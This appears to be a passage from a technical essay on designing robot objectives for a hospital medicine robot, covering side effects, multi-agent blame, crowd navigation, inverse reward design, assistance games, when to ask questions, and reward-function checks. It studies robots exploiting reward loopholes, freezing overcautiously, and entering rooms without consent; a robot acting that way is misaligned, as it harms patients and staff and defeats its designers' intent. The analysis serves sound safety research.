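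The comparison with a random assistant makes the percentages hard to interpret. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so a bystander can count as "disempowered" because the trained assistant failed to help, even though they might have been no better off with no assistant. The large difference between the two columns in the last row doesn't have this problem, because both assistants had the same abilities and faced the same layouts. It is good evidence that the wording of the objective matters most when the robot can do a lot.

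Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse. A hospital that wants its robot to protect patients should therefore expect some slower deliveries and decide in advance how much delay it will accept.

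### Robots that are harmless alone

In these experiments, one agent learned while the others followed fixed routines. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider many robots that all plan, and whose plans cause harm only in combination. In their example, several warehouse robots carry large shelves down the same narrow corridor, blocking people's way. The problem doesn't come from any single robot's purpose, so improving the purposes one at a time would not address it.

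The method has four steps. Each robot first plans its own task as if it were alone. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for the combined effects of the robots' plans. Next, a program divides this penalty among the robots according to how much each could have done to reduce it. Finally, each robot plans again to reduce its share of the penalty, but its own task still takes priority, so its performance on that task may fall only by a set amount, called the slack.

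To divide the penalty, the program asks what would have happened if one robot had done something different and the rest had not. Let R(s) be the joint penalty in state s, and R* the largest penalty possible. For robot i, let m_i be the smallest penalty it could have brought about by changing only the relevant things under its control, such as the size of its load. Then

b_i = ½ (R* + ε + R(s) − m_i)

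B_i = R(s) · b_i ÷ Σ b_j

where B_i is the robot's blame, the sum runs over all the robots, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a linen robot with a tall cage and the medicine robot block a corridor together. The penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. A smaller cage on the linen robot would have reduced it to 2. The medicine robot already has its smallest cabinet, and its only alternative would have raised the penalty to 9. Ignoring ε, b is ½(10 + 6 − 2) = 7 for the linen robot and ½(10 + 6 − 9) = 3.5 for the medicine robot. The linen robot therefore gets 4 points of blame and the medicine robot gets 2, even though the medicine robot could not have reduced the penalty.

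The shares of blame cover only situations that arose under the original plans. If all the robots responded by avoiding the main corridor, they might meet in the service corridor and block that instead. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a program to predict the blame in situations that haven't come up.

The method was tested on simulated warehouse robots, kitchen robots and underwater robots. The underwater robots can damage coral when several of them carry chemical samples near it. When the half of the robots with the most blame replanned, the method reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives did in all three settings. For 100 robots, the version with predictions took 19 minutes to compute in the warehouse and nearly five hours in the kitchen.

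They also ran the sampling task on two TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The rate of side effects was 40.3% when the robots ignored them, 10.3% with the blame method, and 46.8% with a considerate reward adapted from *Be Considerate*. Rustagi and Saisubramanian explain that each robot received only part of the joint penalty and so became less careful. This is weak evidence against considerate rewards in general, because the original version has one robot learning among others with fixed habits, and the test involved only two robots on one map. Still, it shows that adding consideration to each robot separately may not be enough.

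The blame method has two requirements that a hospital might struggle to meet. Somebody has to specify for the monitor how bad a blocked corridor is, and the robots with the most blame have to take on a penalty and plan again. The hospital may be unable to arrange the second if one of those robots is the cleaning robot, which came from another company. Because tasks come first, the robots may also keep blocking the corridor if they can't do their tasks well otherwise. The hospital should instead make access for emergency teams a constraint.

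### The robot that stops moving

A robot designed to put avoiding people above almost everything else can fail to make progress. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* calls this the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that a hospital corridor can be almost empty at night and hold two people per square metre at a shift change. In a crowd spread evenly at density ρ, a robot has about ρπr² people within a distance r, which at the shift change means about 1.6 people within half a metre. A robot forbidden to move when anyone is that close would seldom be able to move, and would stand in the middle of the corridor when it is busiest.

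People get through dense crowds because they make room for each other. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing in place if it expects people to cooperate. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), a planner that predicts people's movements but ignores how they respond to the robot tends to be overcautious or overaggressive.

But a patient with a walking frame can't jump aside. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *HiCrowd* how much a robot's navigation can depend on people's cooperation. They tested five navigation methods using recordings of real pedestrians. In one set of tests, simulated people started from the recorded positions and moved out of the robot's way. In the other, they followed their recorded paths exactly and ignored the robot.

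| Method | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people don't react | Ran out of time, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd: joins groups going its way | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| The same planner, heading straight for its goal | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| ORCA: expects others to share the avoiding | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| CrowdAttn: learned in simulation | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| SARL: learned in simulation | 0% | 71% | 5% |

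All five methods look equally safe if we consider only the first column. The danger is probably lower than the second column suggests, because most people notice a robot, but Zhu and colleagues point out that pedestrians may overlook a small one. The planner that headed straight for its goal had the fewest collisions, kept the greatest distance from people, and stood still most often.

HiCrowd avoids much of this trade-off by following people who are already walking in the direction it needs to go. In 20 trials in a busy museum, Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions and no freezing. However, the robot moved only while a staff member held its handle, and visitors may well give more room to a robot accompanied by a person.

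Zhang and colleagues change the reward instead. They warn that a large penalty for collisions can teach a robot to freeze, so they add a smaller penalty that increases gradually as the robot approaches someone. They reduce this penalty when many people are nearby so that it doesn't outweigh the robot's incentive to keep going. With 21 simulated people in a space three metres square, the robot reached its goal without touching anyone in 86.4% of runs, compared with 79.6% with the collision penalty alone and 80.4% when the gradual penalty wasn't adjusted for crowd density.

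At that density the robot still failed in about one run in seven, nearly always because it touched somebody. Reducing the penalty in a crowd also gives each person's space less weight when space is short. That may be acceptable among commuters, but a patient recovering from surgery needs as much room during a busy shift change as at any other time. The medicine robot would often do better to wait in the pharmacy until the corridor clears, provided no dose is due soon.

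### Scoring success and interference separately

A single score can hide both kinds of failure, so recent experiments report several measures. Zhang and colleagues give the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision, the number of collisions and the proportion of time the robot spends almost stationary. Zhu and colleagues also report the closest distance to a pedestrian and count collisions separately from timeouts.

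Aryal, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the case for separate scores in *Sharing the Spotlight*. Their robot arms stand between a lamp and a wall and cast a shadow in the shape of a letter or an object. When the shadow of a person's hand appears on the wall, the arms should make room for it without abandoning the picture. The researchers used one score for how much of the area around the person's shadow the robots covered, and another for how much of the original picture they kept.

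| Response in simulation | Area around the person that the robots covered | Picture kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 16.3% | 100% |
| Move out of the way | 2.0% | 76% |
| Rearrange the picture around the person | 2.6% | 84% |

Staying still gives the best picture, but moving out of the way causes less interference. Someone who sees scores for both, rather than only one, can decide whether the better picture is worth a little more interference.

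Aryal and colleagues also compared predictions from the robots' planner with camera images. In 22 tests with real arms and a cardboard hand, the planner predicted 21 times that its first attempt would leave the area clear. Three of those predictions were wrong, and a second attempt corrected the problem each time. Covering a shadow doesn't hurt anyone, and the study didn't ask people which response they preferred, so the results are weak evidence about hospitals. But a hospital could easily adopt the practice of measuring interference after the robot has moved instead of trusting the plan.

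For the medicine robot, the hospital could record on-time deliveries, how long the robot stands still and where, and how much longer people take to walk down the corridor when it is there. Counting only collisions would miss other disruptions, such as when a robot in one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations drove into an oncoming crowd and forced groups of people to split up around it. The robot's average distance from patients can also mislead, because it would increase if patients became so wary of the robot that they stayed in their rooms. The hospital should therefore also count how many patients still come out for a walk.

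## Letting the robot ask what was meant

If fewer patients come out for a walk, the hospital knows something is wrong but still has to work out what is missing from the robot's purpose. Most methods so far depend on somebody choosing the right words or weights in advance. A robot could instead treat its stated purpose as evidence of what people want and ask a person about whatever that evidence leaves unclear.

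### Treating a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from how engineers usually write reward functions. An engineer has certain surroundings in mind and adjusts the reward function until the robot behaves well in them. The function is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those surroundings, but poor evidence of what she wants when the robot meets something they did not contain.

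In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. Once in use, the robot comes across lava. The reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the function literally drives straight in.

The reward for a trajectory is wᵀφ, where φ lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains (such as steps on grass) and w gives each feature a weight. Let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote and w* the weights that would express what she wants. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training surroundings if it followed w̃, and calls the average feature counts φ̃. It then assumes that she was more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she really likes:

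P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

A large β means that the robot assumes she is good at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability that any particular weights w are the ones she wants:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is what the robot assumed beforehand. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written, which stops the robot from favouring weights that make every behaviour look good.

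The training maps had no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever she wrote. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, and the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start, provided it began by treating the weights as independent. It does learn that she prefers dirt to grass.

Suppose the medicine robot's engineers set its reward at −1 per metre in a test building with dry floors. On Ward 4, the short route is 10 metres, and the cleaning robot has left 4 of them wet. A dry detour is 25 metres. The robot assigns a 90% chance that wet floor is no worse than dry, and a 10% chance that each wet metre should score −20 because the wheels could skid. It saw no wet floors in the test building, so it had no evidence to change these figures. The short route scores −10 in the first case and −86 in the second, for an average of −17.6. A robot that maximises the average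 would therefore take the wet route, since the detour scores −25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the detour.

In simulated grid worlds, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor data. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The inference was also harder for the cautious robot, because it considered only linear reward functions and the labels were not a linear function of the sensor data.

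This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, and a very unsure robot may not move at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the designer would need to be asked follow-up questions. The designer can also supply more evidence from the start. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each environment, then infers one reward that explains them all. A hospital could write one reward for the main corridor by day and another for a ward at night, without finding a single formula that suits both.

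### The assistance game

Inverse reward design learns from a finished formula. In an *assistance game*, the person and the robot can keep exchanging information while they work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game with two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ is a number or list that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

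Since the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot does better if it learns θ, and the human does better by teaching it. The designers don't have to add asking or learning as separate goals. The robot also learns to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it sees that somebody wants coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for them.

The paper uses office supplies to illustrate how a person can teach a robot her preferences. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with every θ equally likely then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her.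 If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Her own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

This works only if the robot understands why she made one of each. A robot that expects people to act as if nobody were watching will misread a person who is trying to teach it. These games are also hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that is exponentially faster and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the teaching correctly.

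### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the medicine robot comes to a closed door on the way to Ward 4. Its software gives a probability p that it may go through. Going through is worth 10 if the robot is allowed and −40 if it isn't, perhaps because a patient is being examined inside. A detour is worth 4. Asking a nurse costs 2, and the robot then goes through if she says yes and takes the detour if she says no. The expected values are

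- going through: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40
- detour: 4
- asking: 10p + 4(1 − p) − 2 = 6p + 2

| Chance that the robot may pass | Go through | Detour | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −30 | 4 | 3.2 | Detour |
| 70% | −5 | 4 | 6.2 | Ask |
| 97% | 8.5 | 4 | 7.8 | Go through |

Asking is best when p is between one third and about 0.95. Below that range, the nurse would probably say no, so the robot would interrupt her for nothing. Above it, the remaining risk is too small to justify interrupting her.

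The range narrows as the penalty for asking a question rises, and disappears once that penalty exceeds about 5.3. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a robot that has to diagnose its own failure. With its figures, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time has an expected penalty of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy, the expected penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask unless its accuracy is above 82%. That threshold falls to 24% if the penalty is 6, and if it is 10 the robot should never ask.

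A robot has more reason to act without asking when its mistakes can be corrected. REVOIR, the assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), accounts for the chance that the user will reject and correct its action. If a nurse always stood by the door and could turn the robot back before it did any harm, a wrong attempt might be worth 1 instead of −40. Trying the door at p = 0.7 would then be worth 7.3, more than asking. A robot should therefore ask only when nobody could stop a mistake in time.

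The general rule in *Value of Information* (2026) is to ask the question whose expected benefit most exceeds the burden of asking it, and to act if no question's benefit exceeds its burden. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question isn't worth asking for its information if no answer would change the robot's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. It also separates the record of consent from the robot's beliefs, and only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change that record. Our robot needs such a record because, at p = 0.97, it goes through the door without anyone's permission on the grounds that somebody would probably have given it. That may be acceptable for a linen cupboard but not for an examination room.

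### Choosing what to ask about

No nurse has time to go through everything in a corridor and say whether the robot may change it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides these things into *free* features, which the robot may change; *locked* features, which it may not; and *unknown* features. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until a person says otherwise. This protects things that nobody listed, as long as the robot's model includes them.

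An unknown feature is worth asking about only if, for some possible set of answers, the robot's best plan would change that feature. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet, and other paths require moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The building also has a third box and another door, but no best plan changes either, so the robot never asks about them.

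If the robot may ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the one with the smallest *maximum regret*. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking something else. Suppose the medicine robot already has a safe route and can ask about one feature. Opening door A would save 6 minutes, and opening door B would save 4. A third route would save 8, but the robot would have to open door C and move a trolley. If it asks about A, the worst case is that A is locked and B was free, a regret of 4. If it asks about B, the worst case is that B is locked and A was free, a regret of 6. So it asks about A. It doesn't ask about C because the trolley would still be in the way even if the answer were yes.

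In 1,500 simulated trials, the method matched an exhaustive search wherever the two were compared, and took much less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. But the rule ignores probabilities, so the robot would ask about door A even if A was almost certainly locked.

Sometimes the robot starts without a route it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe route or prove that none exists. Suppose both routes to Ward 4 go through the same fire door, which the robot has a 50% chance of being allowed to open. One route also requires moving a trolley and the other crossing a newly washed floor, each with a 60% chance of being allowed. If the robot asks about the fire door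 first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a no rules out both routes. If it always asks about the action most likely to be allowed, it starts with the trolley or the floor and needs 2.24.

In grids with up to 14 unknown features, the paper's two quick methods needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 features, calculating the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, a long delay for a working robot. Both papers assume that one answer reveals nothing about other features, so a robot that has just been told not to move one trolley would still ask about the next. The 2018 paper suggests grouping features that are sure to have the same answer.

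### Instructions with more than one plausible meaning

The robot may also be unsure which action an instruction refers to. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo, in which a language model proposes four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence score. The system discards options that score below a threshold, acts if only one remains, and asks a person to choose if several remain.

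Language models are often confident and wrong, so the threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Engineers collect situations in which they know the right option, and for each one they record 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. If they have 99 situations and want the robot to keep the right option at least 85% of the time, they sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 85th, because 85% of (99 + 1) is 85. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If a nurse says "put this in the fridge", the model might give 0.70 to the medicine fridge and 0.25 to the staff room fridge. The robot would keep both options, so it would ask which fridge the nurse meant.

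KnowNo reached the chosen success rate with 10–24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. That rate is guaranteed only if new situations come from the same mix as the collected ones and people answer correctly. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all requests. If 90% of requests are routine, a robot that gets 93% of those right and only 13% of the unusual ones right still reaches 85% overall, and the unusual requests may be the dangerous ones.

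KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system samples ten sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, describes the results in words, and has a vision-language model compare them with the instruction. If one result clearly fits, the robot acts. If several might fit, it asks what the user meant. If none fits, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction.

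The researchers tested a real robot arm with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. When the arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system that never asked raised the success rate by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but by 15 on ambiguous ones. Letting the robot ask added another 15 points on the ambiguous ones, but this is three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The table shows the share of steps at which a person had to help.

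| Who decides when a person helps | Cup | Inserting a block | Simulated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new system | 6% | 5% | 5.8% |
| A person who watches throughout | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| The robot, when its copies of the policy disagree | 16% | 26% | 27% |

These figures count a question as a single step, which is reasonable in a laboratory but probably too low for a nurse who has to stop what she is doing to answer. Some versions of the system also asked too often. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before scoring the options, they asked a question nearly every time.

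A robot can still often go wrong when it doesn't ask a question. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system on 60 ambiguous requests. The system worked out the missing information in 35, failed in 9, and flagged 16 as uncertain, so it failed in about one in five of the requests it didn't flag.

A robot that asks at the right moment can still ask a bad question. *SG-CoT* (2026) therefore scores whether a robot notices an ambiguity separately from whether it completes the task. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) try to make the questions easier to answer. Their system asks about whichever visible attribute best separates the possible objects. If attributes tie, it picks the one people find easiest to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people in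 which printed text and colour did better than size and material.

After one question and answer, the system identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a vision-language model that wrote its own question and 73.7% for one told to ask about a single attribute of its choice. A question that lists the red, orange and white books is better than "Which color book would you like?" because it tells the user what the choices are. The test used photographs from one campus and assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly. Hospitals should be wary of using the easiest attribute to ask about when identifying medicines, since two drugs can come in boxes of the same colour.

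### Robots that act before anyone asks

Some robots are meant to notice what needs doing without being told. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) distinguishes three levels of proactivity. A robot at the lowest level knows the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. A robot at the middle level knows only the goal, and one at the highest level has to infer both from what it has seen.

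Patel and Chernova judge a robot by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it, counting both the value people gain and the effort they spend. Earlier methods did well when tested on recordings of human behaviour, but recordings can't show how people would respond to the robot. When simulated residents could undo or redirect the robot's actions, one method's score fell from 0.634 to 0.216 and another's from 0.677 to 0.002, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The second method created so much extra work that the residents' net effort rose by 160%. Their method saved 17.7% of the residents' actions, though it disrupted another 11.7%. A language model played the residents, in only three simulated households, so real people might react quite differently.

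Their framework also shows that the robot and the person may believe different things about the world, which the door example leaves out. If somebody steps into the road without seeing a car, a helpful robot should not help them cross. Similarly, a nurse may tell the medicine robot to go through the door because she thinks the room is empty, when the robot has just detected a patient inside. Her answer is good evidence of what she would want if the room were empty, but the robot should tell her about the patient and ask again. Patel and Chernova distinguish clarifying questions, which correct the robot's beliefs about what a person values, from explanations, which correct the person's beliefs about the world.

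A robot with several users has to learn what each one values and whose wishes take priority. Relatives, carers, doctors and the law may impose further conditions. Patel and Chernova describe weighing these against a user's own preferences as a genuine ethical problem. They give fixed legal and ethical constraints, such as Asimov's laws, the highest priority. With that ranking settled, a robot following the First Law would still have to work out what counts as harm.

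### Wrong models, tired nurses and people nobody asks

A robot that learns from people can be confidently wrong if it has the wrong model of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, states its assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and chooses a formula that comes close to achieving it in training. This doesn't hold for a designer who has never thought about patients' privacy. The true rule may also be missing from the possibilities the robot considers. Suppose the robot assumes that it may use a door either always or never, when the real rule is "always, except during examinations". A nurse says yes at noon, the robot becomes almost certain that it may always use the door, and at three o'clock it drives in on a patient who is undressing. Allowing more questions wouldn't help, because the robot is already so certain that it has no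 reason to ask.

The nurse may also answer wrongly. If that happens more than about one time in eight, asking at p = 0.7 is worse than taking the detour. Tired people probably make more mistakes, so asking too many questions can make each answer less useful as well as annoy people. If the robot remembers the answer, will meet the same door ten times and the rule won't change, a single question can be worthwhile even when p is only about 0.03. A hospital should therefore expect a good robot to ask a lot in its first week and much less afterwards, and should give the robot's permissions an expiry date.

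The original assistance game has one human, and the paper leaves groups with competing objectives to later work. On a ward, one nurse may want the robot to use the shortcut while another wants the door kept shut. A robot that asks whoever is nearest will follow a different purpose on each shift. The hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance who may answer which questions, much as it decides who may change a prescription. The same applies to questions used to turn a vague requirement into a formula.

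Patients are in a weaker position, because the robot usually asks staff. Suppose that, of the 40 points lost when the robot enters wrongly, 38 fall on the patient and 2 on the nurse. If the robot's objective counts only the nurse, going through at p = 0.7 is worth 6.4 and asking is worth 6.2, so the robot enters without asking. If the objective also counted the patient's loss, the robot would ask, but it would still ask the nurse. She may not know whether the patient minds, and a patient who is asleep or confused can't tell either of them. For such rooms, the hospital should talk to patients before the robot arrives, then add a constraint that the robot can't enter while the room is in use, regardless of its estimate of the answer.

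## Checking a stated purpose before the robot is used

A rule against entering occupied rooms protects patients only if the engineers wrote it correctly and nothing else in the robot's purpose works against it. The hospital can find many such mistakes on paper, before the robot drives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks for reward functions, most of which don't require a trained robot.

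### Eight checks on a reward function

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks in the table is flawed. Failing any of the last four means only that it needs a closer look.

| Check | Example of a failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewarding means instead of outcomes | Points for keeping to the middle of the corridor | Score outcomes, and keep hints for learning in a separate formula |
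| 2. Ranking two runs wrongly | Hitting a patient scores higher than staying in the dock | Change the reward until it matches what people agree on |
| 3. Tolerating too much risk | One collision is acceptable for every five deliveries | Set the penalty to match the risk people accept |
| 4. Loopholes | Leaving the ward with the medicine still in the drawer counts as a delivery | Remove whatever rewards the behaviour |
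| 5. Missing outcomes | Nothing about noise at night | Add them |
| 6. Counting an outcome twice | Separate penalties for late medicines and for nurses' waiting time | Remove the overlap |
| 7. Tuning by trial and error | Engineers adjust the weights until the simulated robot looks right | Use what the robot does only to measure outcomes better or to adjust the separate hints |
| 8. Incomplete description | "−1 per step", with no length given for a step | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the step length and what ends a run, with reasons |

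In *reward shaping*, engineers reward a robot for the means to its goal, such as keeping to the middle of the corridor, because a robot that earns points only at the end of a trip learns slowly. Keeping to the middle is usually sensible, but the reward also makes the robot less likely to move over when a bed comes the other way.

One safe way to give such hints is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the robot moves from s to s′. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the number of metres left to Ward 4. The robot gains a point for each metre it moves towards the ward and loses one for each metre it moves away, so it can't collect points by driving in circles, a common loophole. If the engineers also set Φ to zero wherever a run can end, including after a collision, every run from the pharmacy gets the same total from the hints, so they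 can speed up learning without changing which run is best.

The second check needs only two runs that everybody would rank the same way, and it tests whether the better run gets the higher score. Suppose the medicine robot gets −1 for every second before it arrives. A run that ends in a collision after 45 seconds scores −45, while a run in which the robot stays in its dock until a ten-minute limit scores −600. The reward function therefore gives the collision the higher score, although everybody would rank it as worse.

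Giving a robot points for progress can also be misleading. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both average 50% progress, but a hospital ward never gets its insulin if the delivery robot always stops halfway.

To test for a loophole, engineers can take a run in which the robot did something undesirable, change only what is needed to remove that behaviour, and score both versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. For example, a robot that turns round at the ward door might save 30 seconds over one that waits for a nurse. If both runs count as deliveries and a robot loses one point per second, the useless run scores 30 points more.

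The last check matters because the missing details can change what the robot does. Suppose a delivery takes 100 seconds and earns 10 points, and γ is 0.99 per step. With one-second steps, the delivery is worth 3.7 points when the robot sets out. With steps of a tenth of a second, it is worth only 0.0004 points, so the robot gains almost nothing by leaving the dock.

### What the checks found in driving research

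Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on using rewards to train cars to drive. Thirteen rewarded means to an end, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

Nine of the ten publications examined more closely gave enough detail to compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the drive that crashed higher. One of the seven awarded up to 5 points for each tenth of a second at the ideal speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of good driving offset the penalty for a crash.

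The other two ranked that pair correctly but still allowed far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues compared all nine with a rough estimate of how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times as high. One of the nine was written for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it. The review covers published research, not the software in cars on the road, and it is several years old.

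The researchers may have kept the penalties mild because a large penalty early in training can teach a robot never to move, as can happen with robots in crowds. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves.

### How many deliveries make up for a collision

The third check finds the level of risk at which setting out scores the same as staying put. If p is the chance that a trip succeeds, and G is the total score of a run, that level is where

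G(stay) = p · G(delivery) + (1 − p) · G(collision)

Suppose the medicine robot gets 10 for a delivery, 0 for staying in its dock and −50 for a collision. If p is the probability that a trip ends in a delivery rather than a collision, going out and staying in have the same expected score when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 5/6, or one collision for every five deliveries. A robot that collides less often than that would score more on average by going out.

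Few hospitals would accept one collision for every five deliveries. If the hospital will tolerate only one in 10,000, the penalty for a collision has to cancel out the points from 10,000 deliveries, so it must be 100,000. The penalty also depends on the robot's score for staying put. If the robot gets −5 for leaving the medicine in the pharmacy, the penalty has to be about 150,000.

The check also exposes a fault in a reward function that looked reasonable earlier. The function gives +1,000 for a handover in time, −1 per second, and −15 for each second within half a metre of a person, but has no penalty for collisions. A 90-second delivery that keeps its distance scores 910. A run that ends when the robot hits a patient after 45 seconds, including two within half a metre of a person, scores −75. If staying in the dock scores 0, the robot could have 12 collisions for every delivery and still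 score higher by going out than by staying.

Points are hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues suggest expressing outcomes in money. If a delivery saves $5 of a porter's time, a 100,000-point penalty for a collision is equivalent to $50,000. That is far too much for a bumped trolley but far too little for a death. (To price small reductions in risk, the US Department of Transportation used a value of a statistical life of $11.6 million in 2020.) The hospital should therefore set separate penalties for bumps and serious injuries.

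Choosing the right penalty doesn't show that the robot will be safe enough. To be 95% confident that the collision rate is below one in 10,000 trips, the hospital would need about 30,000 trips in a row without a collision. At 60 trips a day, that would take more than 16 months.

### Tuning the reward until the robot looks right

Engineers often skip such calculations and adjust the reward until the robot does what they want. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

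Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

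Even so, 53% of the participants wrote rewards that failed to express the task. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A participant who tested only the easier layout could have missed the mistake.

Most participants had given each situation a number for how good they thought it was. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. With these numbers, the best strategy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food, even though the numbers look reasonable. In the same way, a medicine robot that earned a little for each minute it stood ready at the nurses' desk and lost points in busy corridors might never go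 back to the pharmacy.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one training method. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard methods. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking. So the hospital should have the reward checked again if the robot's manufacturer changes the training software, even if nobody has edited the reward.

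Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the robot learn. Engineers can then tune the second version freely and judge the result by the first. Knox and colleagues accept one further reason for changing a reward after watching the robot, that the designers have learned something about what they want by seeing how it behaves.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

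A pharmacy manager who can't judge a formula can still say which of two runs was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, and a program ranks the same pairs by their total reward. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

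where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y pairs that are tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

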